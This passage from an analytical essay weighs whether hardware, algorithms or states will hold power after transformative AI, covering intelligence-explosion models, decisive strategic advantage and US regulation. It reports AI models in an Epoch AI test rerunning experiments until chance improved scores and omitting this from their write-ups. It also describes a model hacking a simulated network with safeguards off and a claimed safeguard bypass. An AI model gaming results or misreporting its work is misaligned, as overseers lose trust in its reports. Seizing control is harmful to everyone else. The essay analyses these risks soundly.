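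The last step is the weakest. By his count, the world adds 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, bringing the total above 200. If the two companies took 30, 45 and 75 percent of these additions, they would end 2028 with about 88 gigawatts, less than half the total. He reaches a majority only by counting operations instead of watts, because their chips would be newer than most other people's. They would also have to outbid everyone else to take three quarters of a year's production, and he called a combined 100 gigawatts by 2028 a very aggressive goal.

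Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives separate estimates of who was using how much AI chip capacity at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100s) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
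| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The OpenAI estimate comes from the company's disclosure of its power capacity. The Anthropic estimate is weaker because it relies mainly on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated its competitor's capacity.

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for 15 to 20 percent of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and the five companies in the table probably for less than half. Much of the rest runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models and the systems that choose posts and ads on social media. The article also cites third-party forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. These agree with Dylan Patel's forecasts but may not be independent of them.

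Epoch AI illustrates how quickly the two developers could come to control most of the world's compute. If they start with a fifth of it and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples, they have about 80 percent within five years. After that, their compute can grow no faster than factories make chips. For it to keep quadrupling, spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year from about $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. Control of the chip factories would matter more once developers can no longer grow by taking chips from other users.

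Dwarkesh Patel used these trends to estimate how many AI workers the leading developers could run. Their compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, and the compute needed for a given level of ability is falling to a third each year, so the number of AI workers each can run grows at least tenfold a year. OpenAI would go from about 10 million in 2026 to a billion in 2028, and before 2030 one company might have more AI workers than there are people on Earth. The starting figure is rough, since 10 million workers on 5 or 6 gigawatts is about twice his own guess of a million per gigawatt, but at tenfold annual growth a twofold error shifts the date by only a few months.

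### When thinking is cheap

Economic models give a reason to expect income to go to hardware even if software keeps improving. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) divides production into machines, which include chips, factories and robots, and the thinking that directs them, which comes from people or AI. The two are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the formula used earlier for land also applies to machines.

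Suppose thinking and machines have equal weight in production and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. With one unit of each, output is 1, and the owners of each input receive half. If AI multiplies the thinking by 100 while the number of machines stays the same, output rises only to 1.98, and 99 percent of it goes to the owners of the machines, which are now the scarce input.

Growiec and his colleagues conclude that after transformative AI, physical capital's share of income approaches 1, while the shares of human thinking and AI software approach 0. Software's share might first rise steeply. The rise would be larger if AI could operate more of the existing machines built for people, because each one postpones the shortage of physical capital. Their conclusion also implies that a tax on the use of AI models would eventually raise almost nothing, while a tax on chips and robots would keep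 its base.

The result requires thinking to keep outgrowing machines. If the machines in the example also multiply by 100, output is 100 and the shares return to half each. Elsewhere in the paper, Growiec and colleagues assume that thinking, machines and output all grow at the same rate in the long run, which under their formulas would keep the shares constant. Since AI thinks on chips, its thinking can outgrow the chips only if algorithms keep improving. The theory therefore gives hardware owners the most income when software progress is fast and widely shared. It also assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes, which may not be true of a developer with a secret model. In Song's model, even a fixed stock of chips keeps earning rent only while it holds output below what people want.

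*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarizes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages fall to the cost of the compute that could do the same work, and labor's share of income approaches zero as compute expands. If a gigawatt of compute rents for $10 billion to $15 billion a year and runs a million AI workers, a person whose job AI can do could charge at most $10,000 to $15,000 a year. But rents would stay that low only if chips were plentiful. While chips were scarce, employers would bid rents up to the value of the work, and the owners of compute could collect the extra rent. If each AI worker replaced a $100,000 salary, the work would be worth $100 billion per gigawatt a year.

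The same note adds that computers need little computation for mathematics but can need enormous amounts for seeing, walking and handling objects. If physical work requires enough compute, people will keep doing it, and earning a share of income, for a long time. This could prolong the transition, although transformative AI as defined here includes robots that have overcome the problem.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, accept only part of the case for hardware. They expect the price of any work that people can measure to fall to the marginal cost of compute, while rent goes to the physical resources that run the models and to verification and insurance. Somebody has to check what AI agents did and pay for their mistakes, and checking takes human time, which does not grow with the number of chips. They note that the first popular AI products produced output a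 person can judge in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. On this view, the developer with 5 million AI workers would not necessarily get 50 times as much useful work as the thief with 100,000, because it may not be able to check that much.

Using AI to check AI would remove the limit, but Catalini and his colleagues warn that similar models share blind spots and would approve one another's mistakes. The argument is strong for the next few years, and perhaps for much longer in medicine or engineering. It is weaker after transformative AI, when machines could also do most of the checking, and in any contest where the side that skips the checks wins before its mistakes harm it.

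### Chips that go out of date

Chips, unlike land, lose value every year, and their owners lose influence even faster if they stop buying while others continue. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, an owner who held a fifth of it and stopped buying would have about 7 percent after one year and 2 percent after two, even if every chip still worked.

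This is a serious objection to the idea that owning chips at the right moment permanently settles who holds power. A latecomer with enough money could buy the newest chips and, within a couple of years, have more computing power than an old fleet several times larger. The objection is weaker against an owner who can keep replacing chips, and the feedback loop is one way to pay for that. Some of the other assets also last much longer than the chips. Dylan Patel puts the life of a data center at 15 to 20 years and that of a power plant at 30. An owner who replaces old chips with the newest generation in the same building gets three to five times the computing from the same power supply. A rival building from scratch has to wait for electricity as well as chips.

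Frequent chip replacement also gives chip factory owners an advantage over data center owners. A country or company that seized every data center in the world would hold a rapidly shrinking asset if it could not get new chips, whereas the owner of the leading factories would sell every replacement.

### Chips that belong to somebody else

The developers with the most AI workers own hardly any of the computers those workers run on. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Which companies look most powerful therefore depends on whether they are ranked by the compute they use or the compute they own. Google alone owned about a quarter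 of the world's AI compute, but it says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers. Epoch AI is unsure whether Google DeepMind had more compute to work with than OpenAI.

How much cloud companies and AI developers depend on each other varies with the contract. Dylan Patel explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that most cloud companies find a customer before they build, because lenders want to see the customer's commitment first. These companies need the customer in order to borrow, and the customer gets the chips for years at a fixed price. SpaceX and Meta can afford to build first and look for customers later, if they want any, so a developer short of compute has to pay what they ask.

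Even a long contract gives a developer less control than ownership would. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their own services, and Epoch AI notes that a developer may be unable to move the compute behind such services into research. That would weaken the feedback loop, which depends on moving chips freely between customers and experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic both seem to want more control. OpenAI is designing its own chips, and Anthropic is buying chips from Google to install with a partner. If they owned their chips, they would not have to rent them, but they would still need a factory to make the next generation.

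## The case for models and algorithms

OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI developers while owning hardly any chips. People who expect the best software to decide who holds power see this as evidence for their view. Anyone with money can rent chips, they argue, but few people know how to get the most out of them. A developer with better AI can also use it to improve its algorithms, so a small lead might grow. The leader can keep its best model private, which leaves rivals with less to copy.

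### What better algorithms are worth

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same level of ability with less computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much less. They took 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, and used them to place all the models on one scale of ability. They then assumed that

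ability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared smaller and larger versions of the same model, which share their methods and differ mainly in compute. They attributed the remaining improvement to b. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Total ability rose by 0.55 a year, so algorithms supplied a little over half of the gain.

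The sixfold figure is rough. It depends on three generations of Meta's Llama models, two of which imply a yearly gain of four- or fivefold and the third a gain of about twentyfold. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to fiftyfold.

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a developer whose algorithms are one year ahead can train the same model as a rival with six times the chips. The developer with 5 gigawatts had fifty times the chips of the thief with 100 megawatts, so the thief would need a lead of about 2.2 years in algorithms to match it in training. If the compute needed to run each AI worker falls threefold a year, as Dwarkesh Patel assumed, the thief would need a lead of about 3.6 years to run as many workers as the developer. Rivals in this industry usually catch up much sooner. The case for algorithms is much stronger if something makes the lead grow.

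### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme outcome, in which one project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to take control of the world. He argued that the outcome depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes days, a project a few months ahead will finish before any other starts. If it takes decades, rivals will have time to copy the leader, and several powers will probably share control. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

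Bostrom expressed the speed of this change as the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. People supply the effort at first, but once the AI supplies most of it, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought applied this reasoning to software alone in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They considered what would happen if AI took over all research on AI software while the number of chips stayed about the same. Better software would let the same chips do more research, which would lead to still better software. But easy discoveries run out, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

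Which effect is stronger depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles when total past research doubles. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, estimates r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose AI does all the research, the supply of chips is fixed, and the amount of research rises in proportion to software quality. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

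| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | about 510 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | about 20 months |

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The formula cannot hold forever, because an r of 2 implies infinitely good software in less than two years. Eventually the algorithms must approach the best that the chips allow, and r must fall.

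In another Forethought paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60 percent chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. If three years of progress took one year, a rival that started six months late would be a year and a half of ordinary progress behind. The gap would shrink once the leader neared the limits of its chips, because the rival would get there too. To turn its lead into lasting power, the leader would have to act before then.

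### Signs of faster progress

Ho and colleagues used data up to 2025. More recent evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Loss can also be expressed as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if four tokens were equally likely.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the perplexity of the company's base models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed 13 of these models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026. It has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, although standard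 scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

This sevenfold acceleration cannot be compared with the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute or better data. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that loss fell faster because OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years. It could then apply two years of ordinary research at once, on far more chips than it had been using. If so, loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

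Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for successful answers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored similarly on this measure, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. Progress on such indexes has not accelerated nearly as much as the improvement in OpenAI's loss.

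Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 39,000 of them could finish such a run in two months. That is about 3 percent of the chips that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The thief with 100 megawatts could do the same run in less than a month if it knew Anthropic's methods.

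The best evidence for the view that knowledge is the scarcer input is Anthropic's statement that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations. Co-founder Sam McCandlish thinks the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that the low figure undermines proposals to control AI by monitoring large chip clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might be enough. But the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute, and the figure excludes the experiments that taught Anthropic how to train with so little. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

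### AI systems as researchers

A lead in algorithms can reinforce itself only if AI does much of the research. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a halfway stage in which AI agents write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model on its own from a fairly vague prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

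METR examined how much this has sped up Anthropic. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the change. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

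*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, offers a rival interpretation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to AI agents doing research, because agents were not good enough then, and nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. OpenAI's progress then continued at a steady pace, whereas a self-reinforcing lead would produce repeated speed-ups.

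Epoch AI tested more directly whether AI can make such discoveries (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

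Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower and seems to have been copied from older methods. After Epoch AI corrected for the slower training and excluded gains that fell outside the task, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups mostly left this out, so people had to check every result. Newer models that probably knew the human technique from their training data came closer but still fell short of it, which suggests that coming up with ideas was not the only difficulty.

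These results are good evidence that mid-2026 models could not replace a research team. They are weaker evidence about how much AI can speed up an existing team, since people can choose the direction and reject bad results. The comparison was also demanding, because Epoch AI picked a technique that had worked, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have matched it either.

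### Ideas or experiments

Even excellent AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplied labor by 100 and compute stayed the same, progress would be about 12.6 times as fast. This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labor and compute. With the same weights on labor and compute but an elasticity of 0.5, progress would be only 2.2 times as fast, and unlimited labor would add almost nothing more. Whether a software-only explosion is possible depends heavily on this elasticity, which nobody has measured under the relevant conditions.

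Developers' budgets suggest that experiments are a serious limit. Dylan Patel says that experiments have typically used half of a leading developer's compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more chips. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but when Tadepalli counts the extra chips separately, AI's share falls below half. Better AI would still be partly responsible for the extra chips, but a developer that could not afford them would not get the same acceleration.

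Speeding up one part of research also speeds up the whole by less. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up AI progress overall by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because progress also depends on other kinds of labor and on inputs besides labor. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents have made METR's individual researchers more than twice as productive, a large gain but far less than eightfold.

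People who think ideas matter more can reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes a sixth of the compute it took a year ago, the same chips can test six times as many ideas at that level. Good researchers also waste fewer experiments. This reply works only if experiments on small models show what will help large ones, which Josephson identifies as a central crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

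Small experiments often do not show how important a new algorithm will be at larger scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments in which the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations of training and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017 gives a factor of 91. Someone testing both designs on a very small budget would have seen a useful improvement but not how important it was.

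This also means that past progress may overstate r. Growing compute has made old discoveries more valuable, and that would mostly stop if the number of chips were fixed. Davidson thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. In his invented example, a company's new algorithms match what the old ones would have achieved with 3.3 times the compute, but the gain is only 2.5 times at last year's smaller scale. In terms of growth rates, this lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 2 would still be well above the threshold, but an r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9, too low for the explosion to happen.

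If experiments are the main limit on algorithmic progress, only a developer with a great many chips can use a lead in algorithms to extend that lead. OpenAI and Anthropic have both advantages, so their success does not show whether models or compute matter more.

### Keeping the best model private

A developer can keep its best model for its own research and offer customers a weaker one. Rivals then cannot use the best model's outputs for distillation, and they may not know how far behind they are. OpenAI's perplexity data include an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, the latest model it had released. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would be unlikely to redact this information if its algorithms were easy to guess or useless without its chips.

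Keeping a model secret is expensive, because a model that nobody can buy earns no money to pay for the next generation of chips. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because employees can leave with what they know and thieves can steal the weights.

The leaders may also hold back from using their lead. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan would rather base limits on what finished models can do, and he wants to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. If such commitments held, they would slow the feedback that is supposed to make the lead grow. But they would be hardest to keep when a developer believed a competitor was about to overtake it.

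### Harm that needs few chips

A lead in models could matter even without an intelligence explosion, because some kinds of harm need very little hardware. The clearest example is breaking into a computer network, which takes skill and patience that a good model can supply. The target already owns the equipment the attacker wants to control.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models compromised a hardened, simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network's designers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, which would rent one H100 for about four and a half days at the price Dylan Patel gave, $13 billion per gigawatt a year. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small,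 weakly defended network until April.

The conditions favored the attacker. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The result therefore does not measure the cost of breaking into a real company whose staff are watching for intruders, but it does show that chips would not be the main obstacle. If GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the necessary skill, it would have failed even on a much larger budget, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra needed only a small one.

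Control over the best model gives the greatest advantage before an equally capable model becomes public. If an open-weight model had the same ability, criminals and small states could use it too, and defenders could use it to find and repair flaws in their own networks before attackers exploited them.

Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage would require much more than hacking companies. To disarm every other military power, as in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, the leader in AI would have to defeat armed forces that do not depend on the open internet, including nuclear forces that have spent decades preparing for a surprise attack. It would have to do so before any of those governments noticed its lead and sent soldiers to its data center.

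## The case that states and armed force decide

An owner can use an asset only if other people leave it alone, whether by choice or because someone forces them to. A company's title to a data center has value because a court would uphold it and the police would enforce the ruling. People who expect states to determine who holds power argue that owners of land, chips and weights all depend on this protection. In their view, power lies with whoever commands the police and the army, and everyone else keeps their property only if those commanders allow it.

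A government that wants to confiscate property or ignore an election needs many people to cooperate, because soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can delay orders until they lapse. AI could weaken this check. If robots guarded buildings and software did the work of tax inspectors, a small group could enforce its decisions with few willing helpers. Trammell notes that a state with a robotic army could suppress revolutions without popular support. Designers could restore some of the check, for example by requiring several officials to approve any use of force or by training military AI to refuse illegal orders, but someone would have to insist on these safeguards.

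### Whether today's owners would stay on top

Even if the courts and police keep working as they do now, it is uncertain whether the people who own most of the capital before transformative AI would still own most of it afterwards.

Skeptics point to the industrial revolution, which ended the dominance of landowning aristocrats even though they began it with most of the capital and control of the government. The growth happened in mills, railways and other new kinds of capital. Aristocrats could buy shares in some of these, but nobody could invest in every promising firm, and many founders grew by reinvesting their own profits. Landlords could also set a farm's rent to take nearly all of the surplus because they knew what it would yield, but they could not tell what a factory on the same site would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain.

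Small losses of ownership add up over repeated rounds of growth. If the existing owners lose 1 percent of their share to newcomers in each round, they still have about half of everything after 69 rounds. If they lose 20 percent, they fall below half after four, and faster growth shortens the time between rounds. In the original form of this argument, the newcomers are AI agents that acquire property, but the arithmetic is the same for human founders.

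The opposing argument is that capital will matter more than ever. Capital here includes factories, data centers and software as well as money, so the argument holds even if money becomes less important. Today it is hard to turn money into results, because the best people are rare, hard to recognize and often can't be hired at any salary. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, when he founded the rocket company Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later with much less money and pulled far ahead. AI workers would remove this obstacle, since anyone with enough chips could run a thousand copies of the best engineer. A rich incumbent could then buy any advantage a talented outsider had.

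I give the second argument more weight on the question of newcomers, because the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats had rare skills, and with AI anyone could buy those skills.

The argument about new kinds of capital still holds, though. Wealth held in office towers does not automatically become robot factories, so the owners of chips are better placed than people whose wealth is in other assets. The case for capital also assumes that the best models are for sale, but a developer could keep its best model private.

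Both arguments rest on the assumption that governments will keep protecting property, but the case for capital includes a reason to doubt it. Since the industrial revolution, states have had a strong interest in educated workers, prosperous taxpayers and willing soldiers. A state that got its revenue and its army from machines would need none of them. It would have less reason to respect an ordinary citizen's savings, and it would respect a robot owner's property only until it could run the robots itself. The skeptics expect political power to outlast economic power because governments and welfare states have long been growing.

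### What a government can reach

| Asset | Can the owner move or hide it? | What a government gets by taking it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | No | A lasting source of income |
| Fab | Not in practice | Little, if the engineers and suppliers leave |
| Data center | The building no, the chips with difficulty | Compute that loses value every year |
| Model weights | Yes, by copying a file | A current model, which needs chips to run |
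| Algorithms | Yes, because researchers carry them in their heads | Little, unless the researchers cooperate |

States have less control over physical assets than it seems. Land cannot be moved to avoid a tax, but Trammell points out that investors can shift equipment out of a country without moving any machines, by putting new investment elsewhere. Suppose an investor has $100 million of machines in each of two countries. One raises its tax, so she puts all new investment in the other. If she earns 5 percent a year and the machines last forever, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. If she earns 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Wear also speeds up the shift. If the machines lose 30 percent of their value annually, as GPUs do, and she stops replacing them in the high-tax country, then after one year she has $70 million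 there and $140 million in the other, even at 5 percent.

A government can therefore seize chips that are already installed, but it cannot force anyone to install more the next year. Governments could agree on a common tax, but Trammell expects this to become harder, because the country that attracts the most capital might outgrow the others and threaten anyone who tried to punish it. Robots could also work in international waters or in space, outside every country's jurisdiction, though a strong navy could still reach those at sea.

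Weights are harder for states to control than data centers, because police can find a large data center by its power lines but cannot reliably find a file. Large-scale use of a model still requires data centers, which stand on some government's territory. States therefore have considerable control over AI as a mass labor force, but much less over uses that need few chips, such as the attack on a simulated company network that GPT-6.2 Astra carried out for $168.

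### Power to destroy

Some economists argue that democracy spread because industry depended on workers, who could withhold their labor. If so, democracy might not survive the end of human labor. Trammell answers that people can have real power either by being "necessary for production" or by being able to do great damage, and that they might keep the second kind of power after machines had taken their jobs. A worker whose labor is no longer needed might still be able to release a virus, and could in principle demand a share of income in return for not doing so. Trammell does not recommend blackmail, but he hopes that societies can deliberately give citizens enough power to demand a say without giving them enough to cause a global catastrophe, much as people took up exercise once their jobs no longer kept them fit.

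A strike does serious damage only if many people join it, so it gives power to large groups with a common grievance. A weapon that one person can use, such as a virus, gives the same power to everyone, including the most reckless. If one person in a million were willing to use it, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people. Any government would try hard to disarm them, and most citizens would want it to. If states failed at this, destructive power could remain widely spread, but it would be a poor foundation for democracy.

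### How much control citizens could have

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing wealth after AGI by how much control they give citizens over the capital itself.

| Arrangement | What citizens control | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners' goodwill |
| Basic income | Their votes for the government that taxes the owners | The state's willingness and ability to tax |
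| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, for a government that is also a shareholder | The state acting for its citizens |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends and perhaps votes | Courts that uphold shareholders' rights |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Particular machines, which they can direct, stop or destroy | Keeping hold of the switch |

The ranking is not strict. A democratic government that voted its fund's shares aggressively might give citizens more influence over companies than they would have as millions of scattered shareholders. Both kinds of ownership have an advantage over a tax-funded basic income, because shareholders receive dividends wherever the company moves, while a government can tax only what it can reach.

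The ranking reflects a worry that a basic income depends on the state continuing to support people whose work has become worthless. Trammell and Ho describe the present system as a game among the rich, in which each pays taxes partly because the others' taxes fund a legal system that punishes cheats. This arrangement could last indefinitely, but so in principle could an agreement among all robot owners to give to charity, which nobody proposes relying on. A shock or a new bargain among the owners could end either.

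Trammell and Ho ask why the state should hand out capital instead of cash, since people could use a basic income to buy shares themselves. They suggest that many people, having grown up relying on wages, might save too little, and that large funds may earn better returns than small savers. Their most relevant reason here is that concentrated ownership could endanger everyone else, since the very rich might turn self-replicating drones into political power.

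Only the kill switch would work without a court, which makes it attractive if courts might stop protecting ordinary people. But one citizen's switch would stop only a tiny part of the economy, so citizens would still have to act together, as strikers do. The police could also confiscate the switches or arrest their owners, and a government with a robotic army would not need the owners' consent to build new machines without switches.

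### American control of AI companies in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most capable ("frontier") models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order expressly created no mandatory licensing requirement. According to Just Security, a national security law website, the president could not lawfully have required licenses without authority from Congress, and courts would have stopped him.

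Ten days later, the Commerce Department used an older law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models. The order, described in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), cited national security. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

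Rozenshtein thinks the department probably relied on export-control law, which lets it impose a license requirement by letter, without public consultation. That law fits model weights best, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send requests to its servers, and it is far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. The government's legal power over the weights was therefore stronger than its legal power over the service, but Anthropic switched off the service before any court had considered the question.

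David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, claimed that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in a way that made a cyberweapon usable. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. Whoever was right, officials shut down a leading product within hours because they feared what its users might destroy, which weakens the hope that destructive power will stay widely spread.

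The episode also affected OpenAI, which limited its June 26 launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On July 8 the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center, a liberal think tank, thinks a legitimate danger may have justified the action against Anthropic, but it warns that a president could secretly favor a company in which he had invested. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that officials finished a "voluntary framework" for such reviews in August but had not published it by October.

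This control has a large gap. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. A letter to one company could not recall copies that people around the world had already downloaded.

In public, the president has asked the companies to police themselves. On September 29, six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). They agreed to run internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, hire outside auditors and give independent board members oversight. The accord creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 (Stan 2026,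 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Congress may turn these informal arrangements into law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which had passed by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

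| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent organizations | A developer needs approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Officials could limit how fast capabilities grow |

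The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, since officials could in effect forbid fully automated AI research, which might give a leading developer an advantage that rivals could not overcome. But most of its measures, apart from emergency orders to halt, would take effect only after 18 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* roughly estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability would fall about fifteenfold in those 18 months. None of the proposals would transfer ownership of a model or a data center to the state.

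### Chinese control of AI companies

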